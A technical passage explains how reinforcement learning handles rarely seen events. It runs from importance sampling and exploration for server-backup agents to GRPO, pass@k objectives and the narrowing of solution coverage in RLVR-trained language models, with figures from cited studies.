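FIRE had the lowest average cost and the lowest cost during failures, with both three and nine access points. It spent more on storing backups than the other agents did, and with nine access points this made its cost higher than theirs when nothing failed.

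Siew and colleagues report some of the values that a simplified version of FIRE learned with nine access points and a failure cost of 15,000. In one state, the estimated total cost was 15.1 with the backup on a different server from the service, 75.2 with no backup and 81.2 with both on the same server. This is the right order, since a backup on the failed server is useless and still takes up storage.

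The two higher estimates are probably still too low, because a 1% chance of losing 15,000 by itself adds 150 to the expected cost. An agent that mostly takes the action it considers best gets little evidence about the others. The underestimates do no harm here, because they are still high enough to rule out the bad choices.

The comparison with the other agents probably exaggerates the benefit of importance sampling. Two of them could not place backups, so they had no way to protect the service, however well they learned. Ordinary Q-learning is the fairer comparison, but Siew and colleagues say that the comparison agents learned only "a uniform or random policy" and moved the service too often. This was true even of the agent trained without failures, so rare events cannot explain its poor policy. FIRE may therefore have done better partly because the other agents had not learned to handle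 normal conditions.

### Somebody has to name the event

Importance sampling requires a designer to specify which events count as failures, know how likely they are and have a simulator that can change their rate. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 but the operator enters 1 in 100, the agent will estimate the cost of going without a backup at 40 instead of 4. It will then pay 15 for a backup that isn't worth the price. More training will not reveal the mistake, because the simulator produces failures at whatever rate the operator sets.

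An event that nobody thought of gets no extra samples. For example, in FIRE's model, a backup on another server always works, so the agent cannot learn about a power cut that disables both servers at once.

Xu and colleagues relax part of this requirement. The designer specifies the bad outcome, such as a crash, and the method learns which disturbances tend to lead to it. It treats the agent's surroundings as an opponent that makes those disturbances more frequent, then uses importance weights to correct the resulting estimate. The designer must still know the disturbances' true probabilities and be able to change them.

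They tested the method in a small grid world where a trained agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes. Ordinary simulation took 19,306 episodes to produce a stable estimate, while the new method took 552. The saving in simulated steps was smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884, because the new method's episodes were longer. About 77 failures would occur in 19,306 ordinary episodes, which implies a standard error of 11%. This is consistent with the variation of about 10% to 12% between runs of ordinary simulation, compared with 4% to 6% for the new method. Xu and colleagues also report large savings in simulated driving.

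Long sequences are harder because the weights multiply. If the real failure probability p is 0.01 and the simulated probability q is 0.5, each slot without a failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and ten such slots have a combined weight of 1.98¹⁰, or about 926. A ten-slot run without a failure happens about 90% of the time in reality but only once in 1,024 simulated runs on average, so an estimate based on whole runs depends on a few with enormous weights. FIRE's basic algorithm avoids this by correcting one step at a time. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a method that learns how to adjust the sampling probabilities in each state. The method also combines several sampling distributions, since a single one may concentrate on one way of failing and miss others.

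### Exploration and chosen starting states

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for visiting states that the agent has seldom seen. It helps when the agent can reach those states through its own actions, as when it can enter an unvisited room in a game. But the agent cannot make servers fail more often, however large the bonus.

In *reward-free exploration*, an agent gathers data before anyone specifies a reward, so that it can find a good policy for any reward chosen later. The guarantees cover states that some policy can reach with at least a chosen minimum probability. States below that threshold have little effect on expected cost, provided that costs are not too large. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and no policy reaches a particular server failure more than once in 10,000 episodes on average, the method need not collect any examples of that failure.

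A designer who controls the simulator can instead start episodes in chosen states, for example with a server that has already failed. This gives the agent plenty of practice at responding to failures. But the agent has to place a backup before a failure happens. To decide whether the backup is worthwhile, it needs the true probability of failure, which these episodes don't show.

An agent can start in every state and try every action and still not learn a good policy. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) studies *Monte Carlo exploring starts*, a simple method whose convergence had long been an open question. Each episode begins with a selected state and action and then follows the current policy. The agent averages the total rewards it observes for each combination of state and action.

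The first example has three states. In each one, the agent earns 1 for moving and nothing for staying, so it should always move. Every state and action had some chance of starting an episode, but 99.6% of simulated runs still settled where moving and staying had equal estimated values of about 1.6, although always moving is worth about 5.3.

Averaging kept the agent from settling on the best policy. The hundredth observation of an action moves its average by only a hundredth of the difference between that observation and the current average. Moving had more past observations than staying, so its estimate changed more slowly. Whenever the agent reached the best policy, the estimate for staying rose faster and caught up with the estimate for moving, and the agent started staying again.

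Oliviers and Vinnicombe designed the choice of starting states to produce this behaviour, so the example does not show that it is common in practice. They also prove that a correction works when the agent updates only the first state and action of each episode. The correction divides the learning rate by the probability of starting with that action in that state. Like an importance weight, it gives larger updates to actions that are sampled less often.

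The evidence for a more common version, which updates every state and action in an episode, comes from simulations rather than a proof. The 40,000 simulations used an example with 13 states and ran for a billion steps each. Runs that began with more past observations were less likely to escape from a poor solution. According to a formula fitted to the results, the share that escaped fell from about one in five to one in 10,000.

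Designers sometimes cannot control how often an event occurs. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to choose a partner for a joint task when many candidates would never cooperate. As willing partners became rarer, PPO performed much worse, but an evolution strategy did not. An evolution strategy tests many versions of a policy and favours those with the best total scores. However, the researchers lengthened the episodes so that the agent could always expect about 100 willing partners. An episode can last 100 steps if every candidate is willing, but 10,000 if only one in 100 is. The evolution strategy therefore coped with rarer partners only when given much more simulated time.

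### Failures that develop in stages

An agent may not need to see many complete failures if they develop gradually. Suppose a server overheats in four stages, and at each stage it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting worse and otherwise recovers. A complete failure then has probability 1 in 10,000. Estimating that probability by counting complete failures takes about a million episodes for a relative standard error of 10%. If the simulator can start at any stage, 3,600 observations of each step, or 14,400 in total, give a relative standard error of 5% per step and 10% for their product.

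Temporal-difference learning can combine evidence in this way because it estimates the value of each state from the states that follow it. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) study a version that solves for all the values together. They prove that it needs at most a number of observed steps proportional to the cube of the number of states, in problems where averaging complete episodes needs a number that grows exponentially with the number of states.

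The result holds only if fairly likely steps connect the states and direct jumps between distant states are very unlikely. The data must also include enough starts from every state. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting states from the system's natural long-run frequencies instead of evenly, the errors grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce any estimate. The overheating server shows why, because if every episode starts at the first stage, only one in 1,000 reaches the fourth, and the agent again needs about a million episodes.

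The proof also covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy. And if a server fails without warning, there are no intermediate stages to learn from.

### When better data do not change the decision

Importance sampling and exploration can correct neglect caused by missing data, but not neglect that minimises the stated cost. Suppose the server fails on one day in 10,000, a failure without a backup costs 4,000, and a backup costs 15 a day. Going without a backup then has an expected cost of 0.4 a day. Even with perfect data, an agent that minimises expected cost will not keep a backup, leaving the user unprotected when the server fails.

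A designer who finds this unacceptable has to change the objective. One option is to minimise conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes, which the elevator planners used to limit long waits. Without a backup, failures occur on 0.01% of days, so they make up one in a hundred of the worst 1% of days. Each failure costs 4,000 and the other days cost nothing, so the mean over that worst 1% is 4,000 × 0.01 = 40. With a backup, every day costs 15, so this objective favours the backup.

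| Objective | Cost without a backup | Cost with a backup | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all days | 0.4 | 15 | No backup |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 8 | 15 | No backup |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 40 | 15 | Backup |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 400 | 15 | Backup |

The choice changes when the fraction falls below about 2.7%. Minimising the mean cost of the worst 1% of days has the same effect here as multiplying the cost of a failure by 100, but the two approaches differ if failures are more common. If the server fails on 2% of days, the worst 1% are all failures, with a mean cost of 4,000. Halving the failure rate to 1% leaves this mean unchanged, so an agent that minimises it has no reason to make that reduction.

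If the measure is applied to the total cost of a long run, the best action may depend on how much cost has already built up, so the state has to include that total.

FIRE handles attitudes to risk differently, by randomly switching between a policy trained to prepare for failures and one trained without them. A user with a risk tolerance of 0.3 gets the second policy's choice in 30% of slots. In Siew and colleagues' experiment, average cost rose with risk tolerance. Backups already reduced average cost there, and mixing in the second policy only made the agent less likely to use them.

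Conditional value at risk usually needs more data than the mean because it depends on fewer outcomes. For the worst 1%, only one run in 100 counts directly. In the backup example, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 days. An agent that saw none and minimised cost in the worst 1% of runs would wrongly go without a backup, because it would estimate the cost of doing so at zero. The same choice would be right for an agent that minimises the mean, since going without a backup has a lower expected cost. Importance sampling can supply the missing failures if the operator knows their true probability.

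## Language models and correct answers that are rarely sampled

A language model that learns to reason by trial and error may encounter too few successes to learn from them, just as an agent that manages servers may encounter too few failures. On a hard mathematics problem, the model may produce a correct line of reasoning once in a hundred attempts, and it learns only from the attempts it makes.

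*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with a known solution or code with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training raises the average mark. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds a word or part of one. The rarely visited states are the steps of correct solutions that the model seldom writes.

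Solving one problem does not reduce the model's ability to solve another. If the model could adjust its answers to each problem separately, it would get the highest average score by solving every problem as reliably as possible. If it neglects hard problems, the cause must therefore be the way it learns.

### Groups without a signal

DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares answers to the same problem:

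1. The model samples a group of answers, often 8 to 32, and the checker gives each answer i a mark rᵢ.
2. Each answer gets an *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
3. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once an answer's probability has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%, in the intended direction, that answer stops contributing to the update.

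If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a correct answer has more influence when it is the only one.

If all eight answers are wrong, every mark equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1%, all eight are wrong 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the time. The model also learns nothing when all eight answers are correct, but in that case it has little left to learn.

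A separate difficulty is that training can mostly reinforce the correct answers the model already produces most often. Suppose the model solves a problem by a common method in 80% of attempts and by a rare method in 1%, and gives the same wrong answer in the other 19%. In a simple model with one adjustable score for each of the three, an average policy-gradient step raises the common method's score 80 times as much as the rare one's, because the common method is sampled 80 times as often. The probabilities must sum to one, so the rare method becomes less likely even though it is correct. This does not lower the average mark on this problem, but the model may need the rare method for another.

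### Many attempts instead of one

To detect such losses, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, called *pass@k*, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 60% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0%. Average pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rises from 25.5% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

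Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, mainly versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

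The gap widened with longer training. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved at different points in training, on held-out Omni-MATH problems and on an easier set, MATH500.

| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
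|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy improved mostly in the first 150 steps, while coverage fell mostly after that. By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 held-out problems within 256 attempts than the base model.

In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the trained version failed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it fundamentally new ones.

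Their own results show that narrowing is not inevitable. With Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms they tested, the trained model solved 69.7% of the held-out Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model. Training also made the models' answers less varied, but adding randomness to restore the original variety recovered only part of the lost coverage.

### Lucky guesses and new solutions

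A base model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

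Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. They checked its reliability by hand, but its mistakes could still affect the result. Guessing also cannot easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues had read the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did for 23 of its 25.

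Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it does not cover a problem on which every sampled answer is wrong.

Later work suggests that training can lose more solutions than it adds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% probability of failing all 256.

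Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on problems for which none of eight sampled answers was correct. Plain GRPO cannot learn from such a group because its advantages are all zero, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. This makes those answers less likely and leaves more probability for others, including any correct ones. The training raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

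*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the lost coverage to borderline problems, where a model can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled one of its rare correct answers. In that account, the loss comes from missing data combined with the tendency to reinforce likely answers. The base model rarely solves problems far beyond its ability, so it has little coverage to lose on them.

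Narrowing also depends on the model and the test. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. This result counts against the claim that trained models always narrow, but it comes from one small model on easy problems, so it does not refute the results on harder tests.

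*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving at familiar steps can also let a model solve a new problem. If a solution needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 1.2% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 12%. The chance that all eight samples fail drops from 91% to 35%, even if the model improved at those steps only on easier problems.

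### Rare proofs that GRPO passed over

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied the preference for likely answers in formal theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks every step, so a lucky guess cannot pass. They used GRPO to train a DeepSeek model on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The trained model was much more likely than the original to prove a theorem when given up to 16 attempts, but less likely when given several hundred.

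They then took correct proofs from the training samples, ranked them by their original probability, and checked whether training had made each one more likely. Training had more often raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, and had almost never raised that of the least likely ones. Missing data cannot explain this, because the model had sampled all these proofs and the checker had marked them correct. GRPO's formula also gives two correct proofs of the same theorem the same advantage. He and colleagues suspect that the cause is the optimiser, which turns advantages into changes in the model's parameters.

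The *unlikeliness reward* gives a correct answer a lower score the more likely the model was to produce it. Within a group of answers, the score for a correct answer ranges from 1 for the least likely to about 0.75 for the most likely. Wrong answers still score zero, so an unusual answer earns nothing unless it is correct.

A second remedy is to update the model twice on each batch. The first update often moves the likely proofs to the limit on how far their probability may change, so the second acts on the unlikely ones. Updating twice doubles the update time, from about 70 seconds per batch to 140.

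During training, plain GRPO solved 7,860 of the 9,600 theorems, while the original model would have solved 7,707. Adding the unlikeliness reward raised the total to 8,023, making two updates per batch raised it to 8,008, and doing both raised it to 8,065. These three versions also had a stronger penalty for departing from the original model. In a separate test, that penalty prevented the drop in performance at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement by itself.

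In a larger run with both remedies, the share of held-out theorems solved within 128 attempts rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. On MiniF2F, a standard test with different problems, the share rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. He et al. report that success with one or two attempts fell slightly. The unlikeliness reward cannot help with a theorem on which all 32 attempts fail, because it only changes the rewards for correct answers.

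### More samples on hard problems

Sampling more attempts at a problem makes it more likely that the model will have a correct answer to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 attempts has an 8% chance of containing a correct answer, a group of 32 has a 28% chance, and a group of 256 has a 92% chance. When Yue and colleagues increased the group from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They stopped after 220 steps because of the compute required, and they gave every problem the extra samples, so the experiment did not test concentrating samples on hard problems.

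Some training methods drop every group of answers that provides no training signal and keep sampling until the batch is full. This avoids wasting computation on updates that would change nothing, but it does not teach the model to solve the hard problems. If the model fails a problem in all eight attempts, for example, the method drops that problem and trains the model on ones it sometimes solves.

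DAPO, a variant of GRPO, works this way. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, it needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms. On held-out Omni-MATH problems, its accuracy was higher than GRPO's (26.5% compared with 25.1%), but its pass@256 was lower (67.0% compared with 68.3%).

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. *POPE* (2026) therefore uses privileged guidance to help a model explore hard problems, so that it does not rely on chance alone.

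### Training on pass@k

A designer can also change the objective from average accuracy to average pass@k. The slope of pass@k with respect to p shows how much a small improvement on a problem counts:

slope = k · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 8, the slope is about 7.5 at p = 0.01 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, so an extra percentage point on the harder problem counts about 120 times as much. Under average accuracy, where k = 1, the slope is 1 for every problem. The weight a problem gets under k = 8 falls as the model improves on it, unlike the fixed weight on riders at the shuttle's quiet stop.

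Walder and Karkhanis (2025) implement this in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* by changing the rewards within each group. A wrong answer gets some credit if a random selection of k answers that includes it would probably also contain a correct one. With 16 samples and k = 8, a lone correct answer gets a reward 0.27 higher than a wrong one. The difference is 0.03 with four correct answers and zero with nine or more, when every selection of eight contains a correct one.

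The table compares models trained on pass@1 with models trained on pass@8, using percentages on held-out problems. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, and Walder and Karkhanis used its easy public subset.

| Model and task | 1 attempt, trained on pass@1 | 1 attempt, trained on pass@8 | 16 attempts, trained on pass@1 | 16 attempts, trained on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
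| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, training on pass@8 raised the success rate with 16 attempts by 5 to 11 points and lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 points. It improved both measures on the puzzles because training on pass@1 had stalled. Under pass@1, Gemma found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles at any time during training, compared with 84% under pass@8.

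A group of answers that are all wrong still gives no training signal under this method. Walder and Karkhanis think the method helps by improving exploration. Once the model solves a problem fairly often, training does little to concentrate it further on one way of answering, so its answers stay more varied. Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. It did better with several attempts than a model trained on pass@1 throughout, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy.

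### Why single-attempt accuracy can fall

For any one problem, raising the success rate p raises both pass@1 and pass@k. The two objectives can conflict across problems because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% but lowers it on an easier one from 50% to 48%. Average pass@1 over the two problems falls by 0.5 percentage points, while average pass@8 rises by 3.5 points.

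In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) observed such a conflict when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pass@8. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and accuracy fell by 2.40. At the start, the updates that would most improve the two measures pointed in slightly similar directions. By the first check, after 125 steps, they pointed in partly opposite directions, and this lasted for the rest of the run. The conflict arises because the problems share parameters, and it depends on which hard problems are in the training set. If improving on those problems also helps with easier ones, the two measures need not conflict.

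Chen and colleagues weight each problem according to the slope of pass@16, which they estimate from the number of correct answers in a group, and skip problems where the weight is very small. On MATH500, this gave an accuracy of 75.6% and a pass@256 of 96.6%, compared with 77.5% and 93.0% under GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 19 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 16 and GRPO 14. Differences of a few problems are weak evidence by themselves, but pass@256 also matched or exceeded the base model's on the other three tests. Stopping training early was simpler and also recovered much of the lost coverage.

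Lower single-attempt accuracy may be acceptable in theorem proving, where a checker can find the one correct proof among hundreds of attempts. A user who has no checker needs the first answer to be right, and more attempts may only add wrong answers to choose from.

The trade-off may also depend on using a single value of k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective related to maximising the average logarithm of p. Maximising that average is equivalent to combining pass@k for all values of k, with weights of 1/k. The slope of log p is 1/p, which is 100 when the success rate is 1% and 2 when it is 50%, so hard problems get more weight but easier ones still get a substantial amount. In the paper's experiments, this method beat Walder and Karkhanis's at every k tested and had higher single-attempt accuracy than a standard method that trains directly on pass@1.
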